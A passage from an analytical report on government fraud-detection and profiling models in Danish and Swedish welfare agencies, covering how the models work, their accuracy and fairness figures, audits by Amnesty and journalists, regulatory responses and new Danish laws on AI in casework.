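| Model Abroad | Pensioners and others who have left Denmark without saying so | Citizenship, entries and exits, income, property, bank account, unknown spouse |

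The first model is a naive Bayes classifier. For each input, it divides how common a value is among known fraud cases by how common it is among other claimants, then multiplies these ratios together. If a pay rise before leave were four times as common among the fraud cases, and a family-owned employer three times as common, a claimant with both would have twelve times the original odds of fraud. The method assumes that the inputs are unrelated. These two may well be related, since a relative who owns a company can easily grant a pay rise, and the model would then count much of the same evidence twice.

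The agency trained this model on 25 to 30 cases, all from 2016, which is far too few for reliable ratios. If 6 of 30 fraud cases had a certain feature, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 37%. Amnesty also worries that if investigators in 2016 mostly checked people on low pay, the model will keep flagging the same group.

The sick-leave model and Really Single look for unusual people without learning from fraud cases. The sick-leave model groups people with similar patterns of absence and flags those who fit no group. Really Single uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides people at random points on randomly chosen inputs and treats anyone who ends up alone after a few divisions as an outlier. The result measures how unusual a person's circumstances are, which is only a proxy for having an undeclared partner.

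The size of the home and an "atypical resident" score affected the result most. Amnesty expects the model to flag people who live alone in a large home or with many others in a small one. Income also counts, because the agency wants to find people whose reported income is too low to live on alone. The journalists found a related variable, "presumed partner", which the unit fills in by searching for people who have shared an address or raised children with the claimant.

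Model Abroad scores a person's ties to each country. According to the agency, it flags only people who have weak or no ties to Denmark and at least medium ties to a country outside the European Economic Area (EEA). Denmark has agreements with the EEA countries that make moves there easier to check. Staff then choose the flagged cases in which the person's living conditions raise the most questions.

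### From a flag to a decision

The models produce a list, which officials call an *undringsliste* ("wonder list"), of people whose circumstances call for an explanation. Annika Jacobsen, who headed the data mining unit, told Wired and Lighthouse Reports, "You are not guilty just because we point you out." Control staff at the agency or in the person's municipality read the file and decide whether to open a case.

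Copenhagen's control unit gave Amnesty the letter it sends when it opens such a case. The city tells recipients that it selected them through a "registry comparison" and will check whether they live at their registered address. They may send a lease, proof of rent payments or bank statements, and the city may call them to an interview. They can appeal the decision. The letter does not mention an algorithm, and recipients often phone to ask what it means.

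Investigators may also look at public social media profiles in individual cases. One municipality relied on a woman's Facebook posts to demand 12,500 kroner from her for concealing a partner, but the national appeals board overturned the decision.

Udbetaling Danmark (2024) told the employment minister in a statement that Danish authorities may not stop or reduce a benefit automatically. Employees must investigate every case opened from the data, give the person a chance to respond and explain how to complain.

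### How often the flags were right

The agency gave Amnesty figures for three controls in 2023. The control for parental leave benefits combines the fictitious employment model with a check on income during leave.

| Control in 2023 | Flags sent to the control team | Cases opened | Benefit stopped or reduced | Share of opened cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single status | 412 | 292 | 135 | 46% |
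| Undeclared moves abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 | 10% |
| Parental leave benefits | 491 | 207 | 72 | 35% |
| Total | 1,414 | 850 | 243 | 29% |

The control team dropped 564 flags, or 40%, without opening a case, which supports the claim that people check the flags. But seven in ten of the cases it opened led to no change in the benefit. In the control for moves abroad, about 315 people had to account for where they lived, and their benefits did not change. The shares are approximate because, as the agency pointed out, some cases opened in 2023 ended later.

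Whether 10% is a poor result depends on what share of pensioners the agency would find living abroad if it checked at random. If that share were one in a thousand, the model would be a hundred times better than chance. The agency has not published such a comparison, and Jacobsen considers random checks unfair because they burden people who are not under suspicion. Without random checks, the agency also cannot tell how many wrongful payments the models miss.

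The agency's strongest argument is the money it saves. The 36 decisions on moves abroad saved 9.2 million kroner, or about 256,000 each, in payments that would otherwise have continued. The agency also says the computer excludes 98% of pensioners before any employee looks at a case. Critics compare these results with the number of people whose data the agency processes. Eiriksson counted up to 2.7 million recipients, some of them more than once because they drew several benefits, and 1,094 cases in 2018 that led to a changed benefit or a repayment. Of the 705 such cases in 2017, about 25 led to a police report. Most of the rest may have been mistakes, or fraud that was too minor to report or too hard to prove.

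The press investigation reported a bleaker figure for 2022, when 4,000 (8%) of the nearly 50,000 cases that the unit selected led to some form of punishment. The agency's own control team handles only 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, about 1,800 of them from the models, so most of the 50,000 probably went to municipalities. The unit recovered €23.1 million that year on a budget of €3.1 million.

Some municipal staff who investigate the flags are unimpressed. An official in Copenhagen's control unit told Amnesty that "more often than not there is no fraud" in the cases the agency sends, and thought that people without casework experience had built the models. In 2023 Copenhagen opened 80 residence cases from register searches, compared with 329 after reports from other public authorities. Other municipalities may be more satisfied, as municipalities rated the data unit between 4 and 5 out of 7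 on average in its own 2022 survey.

### Foreign ties, households and disability

Amnesty International worked on its report from May 2022 to April 2024. It held 34 interviews with officials, politicians, academics, journalists and people affected, and two focus groups with 12 people with disabilities. In January 2024 it proposed a joint audit of the models. The agency rejected the proposal because it feared that fraudsters could learn to avoid detection. The agency also refused to supply demographic figures on the people it had flagged, because it did not keep them. Amnesty therefore could not measure whether the models flag any group too often, and it based its conclusions about discrimination on the models' design.

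Amnesty's case is strongest on foreign ties. It calls the use of citizenship direct discrimination. The agency replied that citizenship has a low weight, can never produce more than a weak tie by itself, and is not sensitive personal data. But a small weight can still change the result in borderline cases. If a Danish and a Turkish citizen both moved to Turkey without telling the agency, the model would be more likely to flag the Turkish citizen. The lack of agreements outside the EEA is a reason to look harder for moves to certain countries, whatever the person's citizenship.

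Amnesty's suggested alternative, checking people's tax residence, would not work well, because someone who conceals a move is likely to remain registered in Denmark. The legal question is also open. The Board of Equal Treatment accepted STAR's use of origin in a model meant to help people, but a flag here leads to an investigation.

The agency's officials told Amnesty that an address with "far too many residents" for its size was a sign of fraud. Amnesty cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people in the Danish majority lived with children and grandchildren, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. The agency's guidelines define a cohabitant as someone the claimant could marry. An elderly mother who lives with her married son therefore breaks no rule, but a search for unusual households may still flag her. The definition otherwise depends on shared expenses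 and housework, has "no fixed boundaries" and does not require a relationship.

The evidence from people with disabilities concerns benefit control more than the models. A municipality wrote to one man to ask whether he was still married, because his wife of 46 years had moved to a nursing home. Others described being asked repeatedly about permanent conditions and being afraid to post photographs online. These accounts show how much distress an unfounded inquiry can cause, and so why false positives matter, but they do not establish that a model selected any of the people who spoke. Few people who had been investigated wanted to take part, which Amnesty attributes to fear of the authorities.

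The agency says it aims to find about the same share of actual wrongdoers in each demographic group. It is unclear how the agency can check this without demographic data. It also told Amnesty that it had not documented the measures it used when developing the models.

### What followed in parliament and at the regulators

In April 2023, a month after the press investigation, parliament's committee on digital affairs held a hearing on the agency. In August the committee received a fuller, confidential account of the controls, so members could examine the models but not discuss them in public.

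Amnesty published its report on 13 November 2024 and demanded a pause. Two weeks later, Udbetaling Danmark accused Amnesty of knowingly making false claims. The agency denied using sensitive data or private data suppliers, or tracking people's movements, and said its models did not predict behaviour. Even if the models do not predict behaviour, estimating whether somebody has a hidden partner is profiling under the GDPR.

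On 6 December the employment minister passed the statement on to the committee and announced no measures. The cover letter, *Orientering om redegørelse fra Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse* ("Information on the statement from Udbetaling Danmark's board"; Halsboe-Jørgensen, 2024), explained that the agency's location data are people's registered address and the municipality or region where they use their health card. This may also explain the "regional contact" input in Really Single, which Amnesty had been unable to interpret. A visit to the doctor can become evidence in a benefit control, though the data need not include a diagnosis.

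In February 2025 the ombudsman, Folketingets Ombudsmand, criticised the agency's handling of a journalist's request for its data protection impact assessment of the controls. The agency had withheld some factual passages because they were wrong, and had inserted the word "can" in several headings. The errors arose partly because the employee who wrote the passages had been misinformed. The ombudsman held that the errors were relevant because they had formed part of the basis for the agency's risk assessment, and asked the agency to reconsider the request. The case casts doubt on the impact assessment, which authorities are supposed to use to find out how their systems affect people.

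Amnesty also asked the Danish Data Protection Agency to investigate. The agency had told Amnesty's researchers that it could act only on inquiries or complaints, but people who do not know that a model selected them are unlikely to complain. The agency's view is surprisingly narrow, since the GDPR lets regulators open investigations on their own initiative.

Amnesty argues that the models amount to social scoring, which the EU AI Act has banned since February 2025. It says they rate people's trustworthiness with data from unrelated contexts and expose them to investigation as a result. The agency answers that its controls have a defined purpose, are proportionate and follow the law. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 support parts of both positions. They allow the use of relevant, lawfully collected data to find wrongly paid benefits, but their examples of banned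 systems include one that predicts welfare fraud from unrelated facts such as a spouse's nationality. Address and household size are probably permitted. Citizenship and the emigration of relatives, which the journalists found among the variables, are harder to defend.

If the ban does not apply, the models may still count as high-risk under the Act, although Amnesty notes that the list of high-risk uses does not expressly mention fraud detection. For high-risk systems already in use, the duties may not take effect until August 2030.

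### Why the control models survived

The explicit legal basis is the best-supported explanation for why Udbetaling Danmark's control has continued. Sections 12 and 12a to 12c of the act on Udbetaling Danmark allow it to match registers for control. Gladsaxe asked for a similar legal basis and did not get one, and Copenhagen also lacked one. Eiriksson doubts that the law is clear and proportionate enough to satisfy human rights rules, but an opponent would have to win that argument in court, whereas a lawyer's memo was enough to pause Copenhagen's project.

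A legal basis alone does not keep a model in use. STAR's tool for unemployed people had one but was shut down because caseworkers ignored it. The benefits agency's control team, by contrast, wanted more cases from the models and could report the result in kroner, which is much harder to do for an early conversation with a family.

Being national helped the agency, because one unit could obtain the registers and specialists that 98 municipalities could not, and no local council could withdraw. But STAR and Norway's Nav were national too, so national status alone cannot explain much.

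Political concern about fraud clearly explains why parliament granted the powers. It probably also explains why ministers kept the models, although the minister's only stated reasons in the short 2024 letter were correct payments and fraud prevention. The control models had the support of all the major parties from the start, whereas the Gladsaxe model lost its majority within days when one party withdrew.

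Secrecy is a weaker explanation. Outsiders had neither the weights nor the results for each group, so they could not carry out an audit like the one that exposed the age problem in Notifications in Focus. But the government left the controls in place even after *Politiken* ran three articles and an editorial on Amnesty's findings within five days.

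## Benefit control in Sweden, 2013 to 2026

The Danish control models stayed in use after Amnesty's report, but Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, withdrew a control model in 2025. The model selected which claims to check for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. Försäkringskassan was at least as secretive about its model as Udbetaling Danmark was about the Danish ones. However, a supervisory body gave journalists a file on whom the model had selected and how often those people had made mistakes. The journalists could therefore measure differences between groups that Amnesty could only infer in Denmark.

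### Why the agency wanted to select claims

Temporary parental benefit replaces just under 80% of a parent's income, normally for a child under 12. Parents declare that the child is ill, and need a certificate from a doctor or nurse only from the eighth day. According to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018) ("Incorrect payments of temporary parental benefit"), the agency paid about 6 billion kronor to 837,000 parents in 2017. Computers made 61% of the four million decisions without human review. The agency wrote in *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019) that checking every claim would be too expensive or impossible.

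Concern about misuse grew after an experiment in spring 2006, in which parents claimed less when they knew that the agency would check their claims with employers and preschools. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) puts excess use at 22.5% of the benefit's costs, and at 28% of men's use compared with 19% of women's. Excess use includes working while drawing the benefit and staying home an extra day with a child who has recovered.

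From July 2008 parents had to get the child's absence certified by the preschool or school. The government dropped the requirement at the end of 2012 because it caused so much paperwork, and expected better controls to compensate. Försäkringskassan developed its model to provide them.

### From a score to an investigation

The agency tested the model, which it called a risk profile, in 2013 and 2014 and then put it into regular use. Försäkringskassan (2025) told the government that its risk profiles use supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from earlier cases whose outcome staff have established. The agency has kept this model's inputs and code secret, and refused to tell journalists whether it had trained its models on randomly selected cases. The agency wrote in its 2018 report that it kept some random checks partly to adjust the profile, so it probably trained the model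 on them too. That would make the model less likely to repeat investigators' past suspicions.

When a claim was flagged, a unit of about 15 caseworkers in the northern town of Skellefteå first asked the employer whether the parent had been away from work, and the preschool or school whether the child had been absent. Until November 2016 the unit checked claims after payment, going back three months. From then on it checked them before payment, usually one claim at a time, which prevented wrong payments but made parents wait for their money.

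The agency changed how it chose cases for control investigations, which look for crime. Previously, a case went to a control investigation if a caseworker found an error and judged that the parent might have made it deliberately. Afterwards, the agency decided before the check which flagged claims would be investigated if they contained an error. It chose those with a high risk score from parents who had already used the benefit to a certain extent, and monitored the other parents' later claims for a time. It made the change to keep the number of investigations within what its staff could handle.

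If two parents made the same mistake, one could therefore face a criminal inquiry and the other closer checks in future, because a model had scored them differently. A human still made the final decision on the benefit, but no longer decided who came under suspicion of a crime.

Control investigators could search a person's social media accounts, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. An investigation could end in a demand for repayment or a report to the police, and benefit fraud carries up to four years in prison. The agency told the magazine that the system flagged applications rather than individuals, and that a flag did not automatically lead to an investigation. The second claim is consistent with the 2018 report, in which a control investigation required an error as well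 as a high score, though even the initial check involved contacting the parent's employer.

### Did the model beat random checks?

The agency argued that the model was more accurate than random selection. Between 2014 and 2017, staff found errors in the claims of 64% to 70% of the people the model selected. From 2015 to 2017, they found errors in 31% to 35% of randomly selected claims. The model seems to have found errors about twice as often as random selection, but the rates are not directly comparable because the first is a share of people and the second a share of claims.

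In the first years staff checked about five claims for each person the model selected. If one claim in three contains an error, and errors are independent, a person with five claims has an 87% chance of at least one error. Errors are not independent, since some parents are more careful than others, but the early percentages still do not show that the model picked the right people.

Counting wrongly claimed days gives a fairer comparison. In 2017, claims selected by the model contained about 1.5 such days each, and randomly selected claims about 0.5. By this measure the model was about three times as good as chance, which supports the agency's argument.

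The model had little effect on total wrongful payments. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 898 million kronor in 2017. Checks on claims the model selected prevented about 28 million kronor in payments that year, equal to 3% of that sum. These checks also replaced most of the random ones. The agency checked 93,000 claims in 2013, all chosen at random, and fewer than 20,000 in 2017, of which 1,065 were chosen at random.

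### Three warnings

Lighthouse Reports, which had also investigated the Danish controls, lists three official warnings in *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. One came in 2016, when the Integrity Committee, a public inquiry, called the agency's practice "citizen profiling" and warned of very serious risks to privacy.

In 2018 the Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF), which supervises the agency, examined the model for temporary parental benefit and concluded that it "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The inspectorate compared each group's share of the mistakes found through the model with its share of those found through random checks. For example, if women made half of the mistakes in the random sample but two thirds of those found through the model, the model would be more likely to find women's mistakes than men's.

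According to Computer Weekly, the agency's own data protection officer objected in 2020 that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people. Many of the Danish need-prediction projects ended over the same issue, but the Swedish model stayed in use for another five years.

Försäkringskassan publicly rejected the inspectorate's conclusion and doubted that the tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". The objection had some merit, because statisticians have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of which conflict. But the agency could have published results on a measure it preferred. In 2024 it told the press that the system complied fully with Swedish law, without identifying the legal basis the officer had found missing.

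### How the journalists got the data

Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency about its models in October 2021. Over the next three years it sent dozens of requests, and the agency refused nearly all of them, saying the information could help people cheat. The agency also refused to release figures it had already published in its annual reports, calling them confidential. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the journalists eventually asked the inspectorate for the data behind its 2018 report, and it gave them the file that the agency had refused to release.

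The file covered 6,129 people whose claims the agency had investigated in 2017, and recorded whether staff had found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases were the most valuable part because they show how often people in each group make mistakes when nobody has singled them out, and therefore how many mistakes the model missed. The Danish benefits agency does not make random checks.

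Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their analysis in November 2024, after academic experts had reviewed the method. For each of the six measures they used, the table shows how many times higher the figure was for the first group than for the second.

| Measure and what it compares | Women / men | Foreign / Swedish background | No degree / degree | Income below / above median |
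|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: the share of each group that the model selects | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| False positive rate: the share of people without mistakes that it selects | 1.7 | 2.4 | over 3 | over 3 |
| False negative rate: the share of people with mistakes that it misses | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Predictive parity: the share of selected people who had made a mistake | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
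| Equal burden: a group's share of those selected against its share of mistakes in the random sample | too high | too high | too high | too high |
| The inspectorate's measure: a group's share of mistakes found by the model against its share in the random sample | too high | too high | too high | too high |

A person has a foreign background in these figures if they or both their parents were born abroad.

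### What the differences mean

The case against the model is clearest for women, because no measure in the table supports its treatment of them. Random checks did not find more mistakes among women than among men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often and was wrong about them slightly more often.

The published ratios imply that women made up about 66% of the people the model selected, compared with 56% of the random sample. Mothers take about two thirds of all days of the benefit, so a model that was more likely to select parents who had claimed more would select more women even without data on sex. This is a possible explanation, but the agency has not disclosed the model's inputs. It would not justify the result, because mothers' claims were no more likely to be wrong than fathers'.

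The evidence is mixed for the other three groups. People with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be selected as others without mistakes. But the people with a foreign background whom the model selected were more likely to have made a mistake than those selected with a Swedish background, so the agency could fairly argue that it was not flagging this group on weaker grounds. The same applies to people without a degree and people on low incomes.

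Both findings can be true. If one group makes more mistakes than another, a model whose flags are equally reliable in both groups will usually select more innocent people from the first. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much being selected harms them. Anders Viseth, who oversaw the agency's models, argued that being selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always decided. His argument is hard to accept when payments could be delayed, and Lighthouse Reports describes parents left without money for basic needs.

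The ratios also make the risk to any one parent look larger than it was. The model selected about 5,000 of roughly 978,000 claimants, or 0.5%. The agency's figures for 2017 suggest that 36% of those selected had made no mistake, which would mean about 1,800 false positives that year. A woman who had made no mistake had perhaps a 1 in 300 chance of being selected, and a man 1 in 500.

The analysis has other limits. The data are from 2017, and the agency refused to release newer figures. Each characteristic came in a separate version of the file, so nobody could check whether women with a foreign background fared worst. The random sample is also small. In a group that makes up a quarter of it, an error rate of one third is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. But the journalists redrew the data 10,000 times to test whether the differences could be due to chance, and found them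 significant.

### The agency's own fairness test

After the inspectorate's criticism, Försäkringskassan designed its own test for equal treatment. It has confirmed using the test but has not said how often or with what results. The journalists obtained a description of the test and applied it to the 2017 data.

The test first compares a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of the random sample. A group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or changed by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which compares their share of the people selected with their share of the correct flags. If the two shares differ by more than 10 percentage points, the legal department's values unit decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

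The 2017 model would have passed. Only one group, people with higher education, failed the first step, because its share had halved, and it passed the second step.

The limits were so wide that the fairness test mostly protected the agency from having to change its model. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have reduced their share to just over 22%, selecting three and a half times as many women as men, without failing the first step. The second step would hardly have caught the problem. Given the share of women the model selected, flags on men would have had to be right about 1.5 times as often as flags on women before the difference reached 10 points.

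### How much fraud was there?

The agency cited the scale of fraud to justify both the model and the secrecy. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year in temporary parental benefit, and that parents had obtained 800 million of this deliberately. Lighthouse Reports traced the second figure to a random sample of claims. Caseworkers had found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency counted every claim with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had examined whether the parents had intended to cheat.

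The result depends heavily on that limit. Nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes count as deliberate if the limit is two days, but just over 6% do if it is four. The agency would not explain its choice of limit, saying that doing so would make fraud easier.

The journalists also looked at court outcomes. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases and reported 1,686 of them to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures do not support the agency's estimate, but they do not refute it, because intent is hard to prove and the police do not pursue every small case.

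Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it says the agency invented a fraud epidemic. In the 2006 experiment, parents claimed much less when they expected a check, which is difficult to explain by honest mistakes alone. But the experiment measured overuse of every kind, and it found more among men, whom the model selected less often.

### The withdrawal in 2025

Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system immediately, but the agency kept it. In May 2025 the agency told the government that risk profiles were an effective tool against benefit crime, while listing discrimination among the risks of using AI.

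In June 2025 IMY, Sweden's privacy regulator, opened a case on how the agency selected parents for checks. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the machine-learning profile just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. On 18 November IMY closed the case because the processing it had meant to examine had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, "Decision after supervision under the GDPR", 2025). It did not decide whether the processing had been lawful.

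Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* quotes the agency's two reasons for the withdrawal. The agency wanted to assess whether the profile complied with the EU AI Act, and employers were now sending it absence data, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The timing suggests that IMY's inquiry also played a part, although the agency did not say so.

The second reason shows that the model had become less necessary. The agency had used predictions to decide which parents' employers to ask about absences. If employers report absences routinely, a computer can compare every parent's claim with the employer's report. This cannot establish whether the child was ill, but it can establish whether the parent was at work, without estimating what kind of person is likely to cheat.

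Because of its decision, IMY did not have to investigate a system that no longer ran, but it also did not rule on the data protection officer's objection from 2020. The benefits agency has other risk profiles, and if it lacked a legal basis for profiling parents, it may lack one for profiling other claimants too. A ruling on the old model would have helped to settle this. Parents whom the model had wrongly selected also did not learn whether the agency had broken the law.

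The agency's decisions can still be biased after the model's withdrawal. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) ("Ethnic discrimination"), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined seven state agencies, including Försäkringskassan and the employment service, whose assessment tool steers jobseekers. It found that they seldom looked for ethnic discrimination unless someone complained. Försäkringskassan had done more than most. Staff working on two benefits had listened to one another's telephone inquiries and discussed where they might treat people differently.

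The audit, citing an email from Försäkringskassan, describes caseworkers who assumed that people with foreign names did not speak Swedish and wrote to them instead of phoning, which could delay their cases. Försäkringskassan had also compared how often it refused benefits to people born in Sweden and to people born abroad, but had not used the comparison to look for discrimination. Several agencies were unsure which personal data they were allowed to use to look for discrimination. Nav had the same problem in Norway when it wanted to test its sick-leave model for bias.

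### New checks on sickness benefit

The agency continued to select claims by risk in other benefits. Since October 2025 it has used a new check to find people who may have worked while they drew sickness benefit. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026), a plan it sent to the government in February, describes the procedure:

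1. A profile made of fixed rules picks out payments with a raised risk of error.
2. The agency asks the Swedish Tax Agency whether the people concerned received pay for the same period. The tax agency looks this up in employers' monthly declarations.
3. The agency compares the pay with the income on which it calculated the sickness benefit.
4. Staff review the cases that seem most worth investigating.

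According to the plan, a match does not prove that anything is wrong. The pay may mean that the person can work more than the agency assumed, or that the employer paid something the agency should deduct from the benefit.

| | Temporary parental benefit, to 2025 | Sickness benefit, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How the agency selected cases | A machine-learning model | Rules written by people |
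| First evidence sought | Answers from the employer and the preschool or school | Pay reported to the tax agency |
| When it checked, by the latest procedure | Before payment | After payment |
| Published results by group | For 2017 only | None in the plan |

The new check lets staff follow the rules that selected a person and see a recorded payment before they open a review. Because people wrote the rules, the profile may fall under the GDPR but not the EU AI Act. The plan does not list the criteria the rules use. A rule that picked out certain occupations or long periods of illness could burden some groups more than others, as a trained model can.

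For 2026, the government instructed the agency to assess whether the profile is effective at preventing wrong payments and whether sickness benefit needs more profiles, particularly ones that use employers' declarations. The agency also had to develop the checks it makes before a decision, so that fewer people would have to repay money. The final report was due on 2 November 2026.

In the plan, the agency promises to count the reviews that find a wrong payment, those that do not, and those that lead to a control investigation, and to measure how much money the check saves and costs. These figures would allow a better judgement of the check than the agency permitted of its old model. The list does not include a comparison between women and men or between people of different backgrounds. This is a surprising omission after the dispute over parental benefit, though the list is not complete and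 the agency may still make the comparison.

### Trelleborg's source code

Another Swedish dispute over secrecy concerned Trelleborg, a municipality on the south coast that was the first in Sweden to automate decisions on social assistance, the benefit of last resort. Its software compares an application with information from other authorities and applies fixed rules to work out whether the household qualifies. It makes no predictions. A journalist asked for the source code and went to court when the municipality did not provide it. The administrative court of appeal held that the code was an official document under Sweden's rules on public access, and the municipality had to release it.

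Försäkringskassan won its own case. It told Computer Weekly that the administrative court of appeal in Stockholm had agreed that details of the control model could help people avoid detection. The two outcomes are compatible. Rules for granting social assistance come from law and public guidelines, so knowing the code helps applicants find errors but hardly helps them cheat. But someone who knew which facts raised a score in a control model might be able to change those facts.

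That argument does not cover everything the agency withheld. A parent cannot escape a check by learning that the model selects women more often than men, and the agency never explained how such results could help anyone cheat. The inspectorate had published similar results in 2018, and outsiders used those results, rather than the code, to show how the model treated different groups.

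## New laws and language-model tools for caseworkers, 2024 to 2026

Sweden's benefits agency withdrew its control model for parental benefit in 2025. That year Denmark began adopting rules that expressly allow authorities to use AI in casework. The Danish Data Protection Agency had required clearer laws for Asta in 2022 and for Copenhagen's training model in 2023, and the government set out to provide them.

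It did so as part of a larger plan. In connection with their financial agreement for 2025, the government and the municipalities decided to set up an AI task force that also includes the regions. According to Ældreministeriet, its job is to identify and deal with barriers to the use of AI and to spread AI tools widely across the public sector. Küçüksu and Olsen write that the task force was to study how much public-sector work AI could free up by 2035, and that it made "unclear or outdated" legal frameworks a central priority.

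They observe that the Danish discussion had moved from whether to use AI in government to how. Critics of the Gladsaxe model could see the lack of a legal basis as a protection, since it forced the municipality to ask for permission before it scored any family, but the task force later saw it as a barrier to remove.

| Rule or bill | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Student grant act, section 39 a | AI support for decisions on the disability supplement | Adopted |
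| Order 868 on workplace inspection | AI in the inspectorate's inspections and guidance | Issued 23 June 2025 |
| Order on employment services | Profiling, summaries, case notes and suggested measures in job centres | Issued, dated 1 February 2026 |
| Elderly-care bill, section 38 a | Ministerial rules on AI in elderly care | Draft, proposed start 1 July 2026 |
| General bill on AI and personal data | AI in all public authorities | Redraft, consultation ended 12 October 2026 |

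### Rules for a single purpose

Danish students with a lasting physical or mental disability can get a supplement to their grant. The student grant agency wanted to use AI to help assess the applications and asked the Danish Data Protection Agency about the law. The Data Protection Agency replied, as in the Copenhagen opinion, that using the system would require "a relatively clear" national legal basis. The ministry then drafted a bill that added section 39 a to the student grant act. The section lets the minister set rules on using AI to support the grant agency's casework.

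The agency consulted the regulator and got a law before it used the system, as the regulator had recommended that Copenhagen do. This is easier for a state agency, whose ministry drafts bills, than for a municipality.

The Danish Working Environment Authority, which inspects workplaces, got its permission without a new act. The employment minister issued order 868 under section 72 of the working environment act, which lets the minister regulate how the authority collects, processes and shares data. The notes to the 2019 bill behind this power already discussed machine learning. According to the notes, the processing was proportionate if the authority limited the number of staff with access to the data and used the model no more than its purpose required. Küçüksu and Olsen point out that the notes do not treat AI in casework as a problem in itself.

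The requirements tightened considerably in the few years between the 2019 notes and the regulator's opinions on Asta and Copenhagen. The inspectorate's model also faced fewer obstacles because it helps choose which companies to visit. It may use data about employees, but a visit to a building site is far less intrusive for an individual than a call from the job centre.

### The employment rule

The employment rule goes much further, because it covers a whole field of municipal work. It grew out of a political agreement to reform employment services, which called for more use of AI and data. KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen* ("New legal basis for AI in municipalities' processing of personal data in employment services") presents the order and its guidance. Municipalities may use AI to

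- support decisions and casework
- write summaries of a person's case
- write case notes
- profile people
- recommend or suggest measures.

They may also develop AI tools and train models, but a caseworker must take part in any decision that uses AI.

The Asta opinion had left open how specific the legal basis must be, and the order settles this for this field. It names the field and the purposes but lets each municipality choose its own tools, so a municipality that wants a successor to Asta no longer has to wait for a national tool.

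The order covers a wider field than the one in which Asta was used. Besides the employment act, it covers work-related tasks under the acts on social assistance, sickness benefit, support for disabled people in work, and the integration of refugees and immigrants. A municipality could therefore apparently train a model on old sickness benefit cases and use it to predict how long new ones will last. Nav lacked the legal basis to do something close to this in Norway. Models for people on sickness benefit would use far more health data than Asta did, and models used under the integration act would reopen the dispute over origin. KL's presentation lists data minimisation and individual assessment among the duties that still apply, but it doesn't list any variables that a municipality must leave out.

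Municipalities have to tell people that AI processes their data, but according to KL they can do this by referring to a privacy policy that describes it. Few people are likely to read one, and some jobseekers missed even the notice on the website with STAR's form.

In its response to the draft order, KL agreed that people should be informed. It assumed that the provisions on informing them and on contracts with data processors matched existing GDPR requirements, and asked the ministry to state that the duty to document the use of AI did too. If KL's reading is right, the order gives municipalities a new permission but adds hardly any duties.

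Because of the *Schufa* judgment, a municipality that uses profiling under the order also needs to know how often its caseworkers depart from the model. The job centre in Lyngby-Taarbæk could not have given this figure for Asta.

### The elderly-care bill

Ældreministeriet's bill would add a section 38 a to the Elderly Act. The section would let the minister set rules on developing and using AI, including the processing of personal data, when this is necessary for a task under the act. It would also let the minister allow municipalities to use health information that they recorded while treating patients.

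The ministry's examples include speech recognition for care records and tools that detect early which home-care recipients need more help. These tools could predict falls, readmission to hospital, the first signs of illness or the need for rehabilitation. Copenhagen had wanted to predict the need for rehabilitation. The minister would have to set specific safeguards, and the section would not authorise automated decisions.

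The examples mostly concern people who already receive home care or other help, but the wording may allow more. Section 4 of the Elderly Act also obliges municipalities to seek out older people for whom prevention could make a difference. A model that searched the records of all older residents to find them might count as necessary for that task. It would predict need, as Gladsaxe planned to do for children, though the people contacted would have less to fear. The minister could exclude this in the detailed rules, but parliament would not vote on those.

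Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) welcomed the ambition to create a clear legal basis and recognised the possible benefits, but asked for thorough ethical reflection. Treating speech recognition and prediction separately would help here, because a care worker can correct a faulty transcript the same day, whereas a wrong prediction about who will fall may never be noticed.

The ministry proposed that the bill take effect on 1 July 2026. When the prime minister called an election in February, all pending bills lapsed. The general bill would now cover much of what this bill covered.

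### The general bill

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the digital government agency, sent out a first draft of a general law on 12 February 2026. The election call ended the process 12 days later, according to Computerworld's *Længe ventet lovforslag klar* (2026) ("Long-awaited bill ready"). On 14 September the agency published a new version, known as the *AI-hjemmelslov* (AI authorisation act), and asked for comments by 12 October. The new version's title refers to "public authorities and bodies" instead of "public administration".

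The most detailed account of the February draft's provisions is Dansk Selskab for Almen Medicin's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), the response of the Danish society of general practitioners, dated 2 March, after the election had been called. The draft would have created one general legal basis, so that an authority would no longer need a specific rule in, say, social or health law to develop or use an AI system on personal data. Its main provisions were these:

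- Section 3(2) let ministers decide by order which safeguards apply to sensitive data. In some cases they could treat existing sector laws as sufficient.
- Section 4 let ministers limit people's GDPR rights by order, including the rights to see their data and have them deleted.
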